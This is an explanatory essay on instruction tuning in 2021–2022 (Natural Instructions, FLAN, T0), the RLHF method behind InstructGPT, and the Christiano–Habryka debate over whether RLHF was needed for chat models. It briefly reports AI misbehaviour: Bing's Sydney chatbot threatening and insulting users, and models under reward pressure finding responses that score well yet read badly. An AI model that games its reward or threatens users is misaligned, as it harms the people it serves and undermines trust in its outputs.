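# Instruction tuning outside AI safety teams, 2021–2022, and whether chat models needed RLHF

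## Base models, instruction tuning and RLHF, and what the counterfactual asks

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow written requests. Researchers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on many instructions paired with good answers. In 2021 and 2022, groups at the Allen Institute for AI, Google and the open research collaboration BigScience did this with ordinary supervised learning, mostly by rewriting existing research datasets as instructions. In the same period, OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems act as people intend, used a more elaborate method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and people still disagree about whether a similar chatbot would have arrived as soon without RLHF, or without the safety researchers who developed it. The instruction-tuning projects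 are relevant to that disagreement because they did not use RLHF.

### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences", GPT-3 produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the Big Bang and evolution (output reprinted by the technology site The Decoder). Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the request as if it appeared on a random webpage. On a webpage, a sentence like that often belongs to a list of exercises, so the most likely continuation is another exercise.

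GPT-3 does this by default, but that doesn't show it is ignorant of the moon landing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed several such failures beside the answers of InstructGPT, the family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior, and noted that GPT-3 does answer one of them, a question about a piece of code, about half the time. A user can also write the prompt so that an answer is the natural continuation, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the request. Two of the OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix of this kind.

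Making a base model larger does not by itself stop it from running on past the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much newer and larger base model from Meta. It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. In its documentation for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI warns customers that such models have not been trained to follow instructions.

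### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the task of predicting the next token and changes the text. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and training lowers the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\phi$, assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the prompt is the moon-landing request and the answer begins "People went to the Moon", training makes "People" more probable after the request, then "went" more probable after "People", and so on to the end.

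The sum covers only the answer, because engineers mask the prompt by setting its loss to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that without the mask, part of the training signal goes into predicting the user's question, and the model can memorise prompts.

A laboratory that can train a base model already has nearly all the machinery for instruction tuning, but it still needs answers to train on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took theirs from more than 60 existing research datasets to make FLAN, Google's instruction-tuned model. For example, a dataset of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" becomes a set of questions and answers about sentiment. Ouyang and colleagues instead paid people to write answers, called demonstrations, and their supervised training set covered about 13,000 prompts.

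### RLHF in the narrow sense

RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues described it, has three stages. The first is SFT on demonstrations, with the kind of loss given above. The other two, training a reward model and reinforcement learning, distinguish RLHF from SFT alone. A "model without RLHF" can therefore still be one that people have carefully tuned on written answers.

To build the reward model, OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked them to rank these. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Each pair contributes the loss

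$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. Here $a$ is the response that the labeller preferred, $b$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two rewards therefore stands for the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. If the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead, it implies a 73 percent chance of that preference and the pair contributes a loss of about 0.31. One point behind, and the loss is about 1.31.

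In the reinforcement learning stage the language model writes its own responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. People label nothing at this point. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes responses more probable when they score better than expected and limits how far any one update can move the model. The quantity to maximise is

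$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. It is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model under strong enough pressure will find responses that score well and read badly. The main InstructGPT models had one further term, which mixed in some ordinary pretraining text so that they would not lose ground on other tasks.

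According to Lambert, SFT updates the model token by token towards one given answer, while RLHF updates it based on whole responses. RLHF also pushes the model away from bad responses, which a set of good examples cannot do directly.

### The broad sense, and why it causes trouble

People also use "RLHF" more loosely. One commenter on Christiano's (2023) *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, complained that the term was becoming confusing. Some writers used it to mean PPO against a reward model, while others meant any training that draws on human ratings, including a procedure OpenAI called FeedME.

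In FeedME, the model writes responses, people rate them on a scale of one to seven, and engineers fine-tune on those rated seven, along with human-written demonstrations. The loss is the same as in SFT, and the procedure doesn't need a reward model. Human ratings determine which samples the model imitates, but the engineers discard the rejected samples, so training doesn't push the model away from them.

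Even careful readers have missed this distinction. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had treated text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model. According to a reader's report of OpenAI's model descriptions under the update, text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME and the similarly named text-davinci-003 with PPO. OpenAI sold both models in 2022. The name InstructGPT is also ambiguous. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the versions on sale used the same human data as those in the paper but a "similar but slightly different training method".

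A good result from text-davinci-002 is therefore evidence that a laboratory could do without PPO, but not that it could do without human ratings.

### What "steerable" and "chat-ready" require

"Steerable" and "chat-ready" are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about RLHF arises because people have different ones in mind.

A steerable model follows written instructions zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) on kinds of task that its training left out. Leaving those kinds out makes the test more demanding, since a model can do well on familiar tasks by recognising them. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets by type and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing of that type. To test whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they trained a separate copy without any datasets of such judgements, and also removed the paraphrase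 datasets because they were closely related.

A chat model also has to answer open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. One of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper, for example, is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. The model must also hold a conversation over several turns. InstructGPT is a doubtful case because each episode of its reinforcement learning ended after one prompt and one response, and chat made up only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use.

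The model also has to avoid harmful output, which can conflict with steerability because a model that follows every instruction will write abuse when asked. OpenAI acknowledged that instruction training could make its models easier to misuse, and that teaching them to refuse some requests, the remedy, was still an open research problem. During training, the company had told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over harmlessness, so InstructGPT was not a full attempt to meet this requirement.

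Finally, an organisation has to release the model, and whether it does depends as much on its appetite for risk as on the model. The delay can be long, as when OpenAI had early InstructGPT models in beta for a year before it made the family its default. The lack of a public chatbot at a given date is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have built one.

### Main dates, 2020 to 2022

- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3.
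- September 2020: OpenAI publishes its work on summarising text with RLHF.
- January 2021: OpenAI puts early InstructGPT models on its API, the interface through which customers use its models.
- April 2021: researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere publish Natural Instructions.
- September 2021: Google publishes FLAN.
- October 2021: BigScience publishes T0.
- January 2022: Google publishes the paper on LaMDA, a language model for dialogue.
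- 27 January 2022: OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default on its API.
- 4 March 2022: OpenAI submits *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as a preprint.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases text-davinci-003 and, within days, ChatGPT.

### Removing the technique and removing the people

"What if there had been no RLHF?" covers two different histories.

One of them removes the technique. Nobody trains a reward model on human comparisons and optimises a language model against it, but everyone stays in their job. OpenAI's alignment team still exists, still has its contractors and still wants models that follow instructions. The question is then how far the remaining methods would have taken them: multitask datasets, demonstrations, perhaps FeedME. (If the history removes human feedback in the broad sense, FeedME goes as well.)

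The other history removes the safety researchers who developed RLHF. This takes away much more, because those researchers did more than reinforcement learning. According to its title page, InstructGPT was a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team. The team hired about 40 contractors, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also trained the earliest InstructGPT models on demonstrations alone.

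Ouyang and colleagues trained a supervised model as a baseline for InstructGPT, using the same base model and the same contractors but no reinforcement learning. Its quality is about the most direct evidence there is on what would have happened without RLHF. It is close to useless for judging what would have happened without the team that built it, because its quality doesn't show when anyone else would have thought of paying for demonstrations. FLAN and T0 are better evidence on that question, to the extent that their makers worked independently of the safety teams.

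Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and other tasks. This suggests that others might have applied the technique to language models even if OpenAI's safety researchers had never taken it up. It has no bearing on whether chat models needed the technique.

Computing power hardly matters in either history, because any company that could train the base model could also tune it. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second). Supervised tuning of the same model took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning version took 60, which is under two percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

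Data was a more difficult obstacle. OpenAI wanted to train on requests from its own customers, but they seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, presumably because it responded to them so poorly. The team had to ask its contractors to write the first batch of prompts. It trained a model on the answers, gave customers access to that model, and only then received many real instructions. Without those researchers, somebody else would have had to start this process, and would have needed a reason to do so before any product had shown that it was profitable.

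## Two views of whether RLHF was needed

In late January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had made little difference to the commercial progress of language models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote the most detailed objection in the comments. He thought RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success.

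The question mattered to both men because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Some people in AI safety feared that RLHF made language models more useful and profitable, which would bring money into the field and speed up the development of dangerous systems. If they were right, safety researchers had done harm with a method they had developed for safety. Part of the dispute is factual and concerns what companies could have built and sold without the method, or without the people behind it. Whether faster progress is harmful is a separate question.

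Christiano and Habryka each had a stake in the answer. Christiano had run the team that refined RLHF for language models, before leaving OpenAI at the start of 2021. If RLHF was commercially decisive, his work did more damage by his critics' standard, which gave him a reason to play down its importance. But people who develop a method are also often tempted to overrate it. Habryka had been telling people for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and ChatGPT seemed to prove him right.

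### Christiano: the substitutes were nearly as good

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", meaning what companies earned from their models. He thought imitation learning, which for language models amounts to supervised fine-tuning on good answers, worked nearly as well. He added that engineers could fix many of the obvious faults with cruder tricks, and that making models behave was still a secondary influence on revenue.

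Habryka asked how anyone could believe this right after ChatGPT. Christiano replied with other explanations for its success. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to end users, whereas it had aimed its earlier models at developers building products on them. It had also made ChatGPT easy for far more people to try. And the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so the chatbot surprised people and went viral.

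A company could build a chat model without reinforcement learning by collecting good conversations, fine-tuning a model on them with the ordinary supervised loss and putting the result on a website. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar.

He also thought that earlier chatbots had disappointed people mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. OpenAI made ChatGPT from its GPT-3.5 series, which was considerably more capable than the GPT-3 of 2020. In his view, something like ChatGPT was overdue, because language models could by then do much more than people believed. If ChatGPT had not made people realize this, GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, probably would have.

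Christiano also considered what would have happened without the safety researchers, rather than without RLHF itself. He argued that other people would have taken up RLHF once it was worth money. His team had worked on it before it had much commercial importance, and he expected that somebody else would otherwise have done so later, "when it mattered". As models improve, RLHF becomes more valuable and easier to carry out, and more companies have a reason to try it, so a method like this is unlikely to stay neglected for long when it is about to become important.

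The two arguments support each other. If supervised tuning and cruder tricks are good enough, nobody needs RLHF, and if they fall short, companies notice and look for something better. Christiano said that if there is a likely world in which people never adopt RLHF, it is one where the alternatives work just as well. RLHF could have mattered a great deal only if the alternatives were poor and companies were slow to react.

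Christiano reasoned more generally that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress should usually be a small part of the total, because they were a small fraction of the people working on AI, they were not trying to speed it up, and extra effort in a crowded field brings diminishing returns. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this conclusion, but thought his critics had mostly not engaged with the details realistically.

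His own account of the work also gives some support to the other view. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. An early attempt with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. The team that Geoffrey Irving started at OpenAI in 2018 had to build a good deal of infrastructure before it completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's original schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. A rival who started in 2021 would have had better models and could have read the team's papers, but fewer papers would have existed without those researchers.

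### Habryka: RLHF was the difference that counted

Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3, which caused far less of a stir, and he wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between the two. He saw ChatGPT as the start of an arms race between Google and Microsoft, worth something like ten billion dollars of extra investment in AI.

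Habryka then asked why nobody else had done RLHF. If it was bound to come along as soon as it was useful, he argued, other companies should have been building it while GPT-3 was on the market. He said that no other laboratory focused on making AI more powerful, rather than safer, had set up its own RLHF pipeline in that time. The one exception was Anthropic, which he thought shouldn't count because many of its staff had worked at OpenAI. He gave the interval between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022. The longer interval makes the inactivity he described more striking, but it also left more time for the other improvements Christiano had in mind.

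Habryka also recalled that, before ChatGPT, people who defended work on RLHF used to deny that it would help much with selling language models. Christiano, if Habryka remembered correctly, had reasoned that profit-minded researchers would already be working on RLHF if it removed a serious commercial obstacle, and since they weren't, it probably didn't. Habryka thought ChatGPT had refuted that conclusion. He also complained that the same people had claimed RLHF might well not happen without them, so they could hardly argue now that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undone.

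Christiano had said that supervised training on good dialogues would have done almost the same job as RLHF, and Habryka thought this was probably the crux of their disagreement. He thought that RLHF was "substantially more flexible" in the behaviour it could target, and that producing good enough supervised data would have taken much more work.

The difference arises because people have to write answers for supervised tuning but only compare them for RLHF. Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to insult politicians. Its contractors can write many polite answers to questions about politicians and hope the model generalises from them. With RLHF, they can also mark down the insults the model produces, including those nobody would have thought to write a counterexample for.

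Habryka put particular weight on this kind of control. He said controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and he thought they would have been much harder to prevent with supervised data. Another commenter made a similar but more moderate guess that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly while doing much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care mostly about the bad answers. If so, a test of average helpfulness could show only a small advantage for RLHF even if it had a large effect on the decision to release.

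Christiano disagreed about which method gives finer control. He thought supervised data was "way more fine-grained" because the person writing a demonstration chooses every word, but he accepted that supervised tuning gives worse results. The two sides seem to have meant different things by control. A demonstration specifies exactly how to answer one request, while a reward model can discourage a fault across many requests that have no demonstration.

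In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began threatening and insulting users. Habryka took this as support for his view, relying on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF.

### Where they were comparing different things

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Habryka compared ChatGPT with the untuned GPT-3, while Christiano compared it with a hypothetical version that OpenAI had tuned on good conversations and released in the same way. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including a stronger base model, demonstrations, human ratings, reinforcement learning and a chat interface. RLHF in the narrow sense is only one of these. A person could think that the changes as a whole were indispensable and still agree with Christiano about the reinforcement learning.

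Habryka's argument about flexible targets avoids this problem because it compares RLHF directly with supervised data. His claim that no capabilities laboratory was building RLHF doesn't depend on the baseline either, but it concerns the researchers more than the technique. If he is right, the researchers who did build RLHF look hard to replace, even if supervised tuning would have been enough.

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had led the development of PPO. According to Christiano, he had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so without any earlier work on RLHF. Christiano thought that Schulman, who also had similar tastes in research, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself partly motivated by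 safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams in organisations that Christiano had not influenced. This is a reasonable standard, but it was hard to meet because so few people had done RLHF work and they moved between employers. Irving, for example, left OpenAI for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so a team there might not have qualified.

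They also differed in how they think about history. Christiano said that he looks more to fundamentals, such as the strength of the models and the money available, while Habryka sees more contingency. Christiano objected that the total credit would be too large if Habryka's way of assigning it were also applied to Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the existence of OpenAI and everything else that affected spending on AI.

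Later in the exchange, Christiano partly defended Habryka on this point. When causes are independent, their variances must add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects can add up to more than the overall standard deviation. If a hundred equal, independent causes account for all the variation in investment, each accounts for a hundredth of the variance. The typical effect of each is the square root of that, a tenth of the overall standard deviation, so the hundred effects add up to ten times the standard deviation. Listing other things that had large effects is therefore not enough to rule out a large effect from RLHF.

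Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either did no good, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anybody has is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. He wanted researchers to get past RLHF early so that they could start on harder problems. But if safety researchers brought forward the benefits of RLHF, they presumably also brought forward whatever commercial effects it had. That leaves the two men disagreeing about how long the delay would have been without that work and how much anyone would have noticed it.

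Christiano also conceded that the better argument for harm was that safety-minded researchers had helped to train language models at all, and he thought RLHF was not the important part. If he is right, removing those researchers could have changed events more than removing RLHF.

### Later statements

A shorter version of Christiano's view appeared in a later forum discussion about whether it is safe to talk publicly about the obstacles to human-level AI. Leo Gao, a co-author of T0, had argued that people who work on alignment seldom speed up AI by accident. He said that it is hard to persuade researchers to change direction, that often everyone already knows what the obstacle is and lacks only a way to overcome it, and that it is harder to make progress by accident than by trying. Someone asked whether the safety community had in fact done a lot to advance capabilities. The reply, probably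 also by Gao, addressed RLHF directly.

The reply's author considered instruction tuning without reinforcement learning a "very obvious" step for anyone who wanted to sell a base model, and mentioned that several projects had done similar work at the same time as InstructGPT. The reply did not name them, but FLAN and T0 are the likely candidates. The author thought PPO improved on supervised tuning, though not dramatically, and the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 seemed to support this. In this view, a laboratory with a powerful base model could have built a chatbot even if RLHF had not existed.

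The concurrent projects provide evidence of what other people did, which Christiano's argument lacked because he had mostly predicted what they would have done. If Gao wrote the reply, he was well placed to know how the idea arose, but he also had an interest in how people regarded his own project. The same reply dismissed most later work on RLHF as capabilities research with little value for alignment, so it wasn't a general defense of RLHF research.

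The reply also credited ChatGPT's interface, which was much more intuitive to use. OpenAI already offered instruction-following GPT-3.5 models through its API and the Playground, a web page for trying models out, but they had not taken off in the same way. Although the models were similar, this comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the interface, because the interface and the training method both changed within about a week. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, the version trained with PPO, only days before ChatGPT. Until then, the best instruction-following model it offered was text-davinci-002.

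People had already argued about this under Christiano's post. One commenter guessed that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have seemed about as impressive to a journalist or an investor. Another had gotten poor results using text-davinci-002 to generate dialogues and run some small Turing tests (in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person). This commenter found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, but admitted that bad prompting could explain the difference. Others suggested that ChatGPT could keep track of more of the conversation, which would improve a dialogue for reasons unrelated to RLHF.

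Christiano added a footnote long after the original post because readers had understood the post in very different ways. He still thought highly of RLHF, but he also still thought that people overestimate how much it changes a system's behaviour compared with the training methods that would have been used instead. The footnote made this comparison more explicit than the post had.

The other view is still taught. In the 2026 lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a tuned model gives a two-sentence answer to the question about the American president in 2006, then stops. The slides then present ChatGPT as the point where RLHF made models "even easier to use", and list the gains as direct conversational answers, a concise and helpful style, and everyday usability. This is close to Habryka's view, but it does little to settle the argument,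 because well-chosen written answers can also teach format and style, and Christiano would attribute the everyday usefulness largely to how OpenAI presented the product.

### Five points on which the views part

1. Independence. The concurrent projects show that instruction tuning was an obvious idea only if their makers came to it without much help from the safety teams. Habryka discounted Anthropic because of its ties to OpenAI, and one would have to ask the same about the Allen Institute for AI, Google and BigScience. It also matters what exactly they arrived at, since tuning on research datasets is some way from paying people to write answers to customers' requests.

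2. Open-ended requests. Questions in research datasets often have one right answer, and users' requests often don't. On Christiano's view, either the skill of following instructions carries over to such requests, or a company that saw it fail would soon have bought better data. If it carries over badly and nobody else was about to collect demonstrations, the existence of FLAN and T0 says much less about when a useful assistant would have appeared.

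3. Supervised tuning alone. Christiano and Habryka agreed that RLHF gives better results than supervised tuning, and disagreed about how much better. The answer may depend on whether one measures average helpfulness or the rate of embarrassing output, on which Habryka's case relies heavily.

4. Conversation. Christiano's boldest claim is that supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect as ChatGPT. To test it, one needs chatbots that companies actually trained in this way, preferably on base models of similar strength, because a poor result from a weak model would tell us little about the training method.

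5. Release. Someone still has to put the chatbot in front of the public, and the public has to like it. If ChatGPT succeeded because it was convenient and came as a surprise, a supervised model could have done the same, provided that a company dared to release it. Habryka would expect companies to hesitate over a model that they could not reliably keep from causing a scandal. In that case the missing technique would have delayed the product even if the model was otherwise good enough.

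## How Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 were built and what they showed

Natural Instructions from the Allen Institute for AI, FLAN from Google and T0 from BigScience provide most of the evidence on what instruction tuning could do without RLHF in 2021. All three reused datasets that already contained the right answers, so the teams had to write very few. They then tested whether the tuned models could follow instructions for tasks left out of training.

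### From a dataset to an instruction

Google and BigScience both used natural language inference as a test. In this task, a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, quote the first training example from Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a well-known dataset for this task. The premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". The example also has a label, a code that here indicates the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

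A template turns these three fields into an instruction and an answer. One template for RTE in FLAN prints the premise, asks whether one can conclude the hypothesis from it, and lists the permitted answers. With the fields filled in, the input looks like this:

> No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."? Options: yes, no.

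The target, the text the model should produce, is "no". Other templates word the same example differently, such as T0's "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?"

Training uses the ordinary supervised loss. If "no" is a single token, a model that gives it a 20 percent probability has a loss of 1.61 on this example, and one that gives it 90 percent has a loss of 0.11.

Wei and colleagues could use an example like this to train the copy of FLAN they tested on translation, but not the copy they tested on natural language inference. For that copy, only the wording of the instruction indicated what the task was.

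To score a yes-or-no answer, researchers often compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and take the higher one as its answer. Wei and colleagues noted that a model may divide the probability of an affirmative answer among many phrasings, which leaves less for the word "yes" itself. They therefore listed the options in the prompt to indicate which words the model should use.

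### Natural Instructions

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) started from existing instructions. Many language datasets come from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who follow written instructions from the researchers who hire them. Mishra and colleagues obtained these instructions and the raw data from the creators of nine datasets, mostly for question answering.

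Making a dataset usually took several steps. QASC, for example, took seven, including writing a fact, combining facts, writing a question and inventing wrong answers. Natural Instructions turned each step into a separate task, which gave 61 tasks with 193,000 examples.

The original instructions varied widely, so the team edited them to fit a common schema. Each task has a title, a one-sentence prompt, a longer definition, a list of things to avoid and a note of anything to emphasize. It also has worked examples, on average about five good and two bad, with reasons and suggested corrections. Each task took five to 34 hours to prepare. Independent annotators answered 240 of the questions and got more than 96 percent right, so unclear instructions can't explain much of the models' failure.

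The model was BART, which had 140 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The team tuned BART with and without the instructions and tested both versions on tasks outside the training set. They also gave the full instructions to GPT-3 without tuning it themselves. The scores below are in ROUGE-L, which rates how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

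| Left out of training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks chosen at random | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All tasks of writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the writing of questions for QASC | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions helped in every case. Mishra and colleagues report a gain of "19%" for the random split, but this is a gain of 19 points, from 13 to 32, which more than doubled the score.

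The full instructions contain solved examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. However, the prompt and definition alone brought the average score to 30, nearly as high as with the full instructions. The definition helped most on classification tasks, where it raised the score from 7 to 50. Mishra and colleagues suggested that a few examples are a poor way to explain a set of categories. On question-writing tasks, examples helped more than the definition did.

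Training on more tasks also improved results on new tasks when the input included the instructions, but made no real difference otherwise. This is some of the earliest evidence that a model can learn a general ability to use instructions, not just a set of separate skills.

BART beat GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times its size, on the random split, but this result depended on the bad examples in the full instructions. Removing them raised GPT-3's score from 24 to 44 and BART's only from 32 to 35, which put GPT-3 ahead. The GPT-3 model tested was OpenAI's davinci-instruct, which, judging by its name, was an early instruction-following version rather than the plain base model.

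The instruction-tuned BART was still far from useful. Copies the team trained directly on each test task scored 66 on average, about twice as much as the instruction-tuned model. When asked to write a question from a fact about measuring the volume of substances, it produced "How many substances are there in volume?" Nearly half of the errors the team examined on this task were similarly vague or nonsensical questions.

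### FLAN's data and training

Wei and colleagues used LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model almost a thousand times larger than BART. LaMDA-PT is the base model for Google's dialogue system LaMDA, before any tuning for dialogue. They grouped 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. With a dataset of film reviews, for instance, the model might be asked to write a review.

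The datasets differed greatly in size, and with simple random sampling the largest would have crowded out the rest. The team first cut every dataset to at most 30,000 examples. They then sampled in proportion to size, but gave a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, its share of the training mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, 3000)}$$

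where the sum runs over all the datasets. Suppose a mixture has three datasets, with 1,000, 30,000 and 300,000 examples. They count as 1,000, 3,000 and 3,000, which makes 7,000 in total, so their shares are 14.3, 42.9 and 42.9 percent. Without any cap, the shares would be 0.3, 9.1 and 90.6 percent, and the model would see almost nothing but the largest dataset.

The rule also gives the model more chances to memorise examples from the smallest dataset. That dataset now supplies one in seven training examples but contains only 1,000, so each of its examples comes up ten times as often as an example from either of the others.

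Training FLAN took 30,000 steps and about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Each step covered 8,192 tokens, so the run used about 246 million. LaMDA-PT had been pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as many.

### FLAN's results

FLAN averaged 78.3 percent across its templates on RTE, where guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-3 had scored 63.5 percent without worked examples, and a model trained on RTE reached 92.5. FLAN's base model scored 73.3, so much of the lead over GPT-3 on this dataset came from the base model rather than the tuning.

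FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of the 25 datasets where the two were compared. On ten datasets, it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on a small labelled sample, so FLAN's scores are somewhat higher than a user would get by typing the first wording that came to mind. They also reported the average over templates, and GPT-3's results probably benefited from a similar choice of prompt.

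FLAN did well on tasks that people naturally express as instructions, such as translation, question answering and inference. It gained much less on tasks that amount to finishing a text. It beat its base model on only three of seven tasks in commonsense reasoning and in working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to. On Winogrande, where the model picks the ending that fits a sentence about two people, the score fell from 68.3 to 67.3 percent. Wei and colleagues explained that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks because a base model already continues text.

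In these comparisons, the base model did so badly on FLAN's instructions that the team tested it on the prompts from the GPT-3 paper instead, which look more like ordinary text. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, for example, the base model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". FLAN could follow instructions as a person would write them, which matters as much as the gain in accuracy to somebody who wants a steerable model.

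FLAN still failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when the team asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it.

### What made FLAN work

In one of three experiments on where the gains came from, Wei and colleagues kept three clusters for testing and trained on the others, increasing the number from one to seven. Average performance on the test clusters improved with nearly every addition (sentiment analysis contributed little) and had not levelled off at seven. More datasets within each cluster also helped. More templates per dataset hardly helped, which surprised the team because they had written ten for each to stop the model from fixing on one wording.

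They also tested whether the instructions mattered, since training on many tasks might help by itself. They trained one version of the model on only inputs and answers, such as an English sentence followed by a French one, and another with the name of the task and dataset before each input. When the team tested all the versions on written instructions, FLAN averaged 55.2 over four task clusters, the version with names 46.6 and the version with neither 37.3. On inference tasks, the version with names did better than FLAN if it was also given a name at test time, but this was largely due to a single dataset with 56 test examples.

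The last experiment varied model size from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning clearly improved performance on new tasks at 68 and 137 billion but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that a small model may use up all its capacity learning the 40 or so training tasks, while a large one has enough left over to learn how to follow instructions.

If that were generally true, only the few organisations with very large models could have used instruction tuning. BigScience published contrary evidence a month later.

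### T0

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues aimed for a model that could handle new tasks without being enormous or depending on the exact wording of the prompt. They needed varied instructions, so they built a tool for writing templates and invited other researchers to use it. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries took part. The resulting public collection held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and the team used part of it for T0.

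The main rule was that prompts should make sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The team also encouraged contributors to be creative. In one prompt for a dataset of duplicate questions, the user is a Quora administrator who has found two posts and wants to know whether to merge them.

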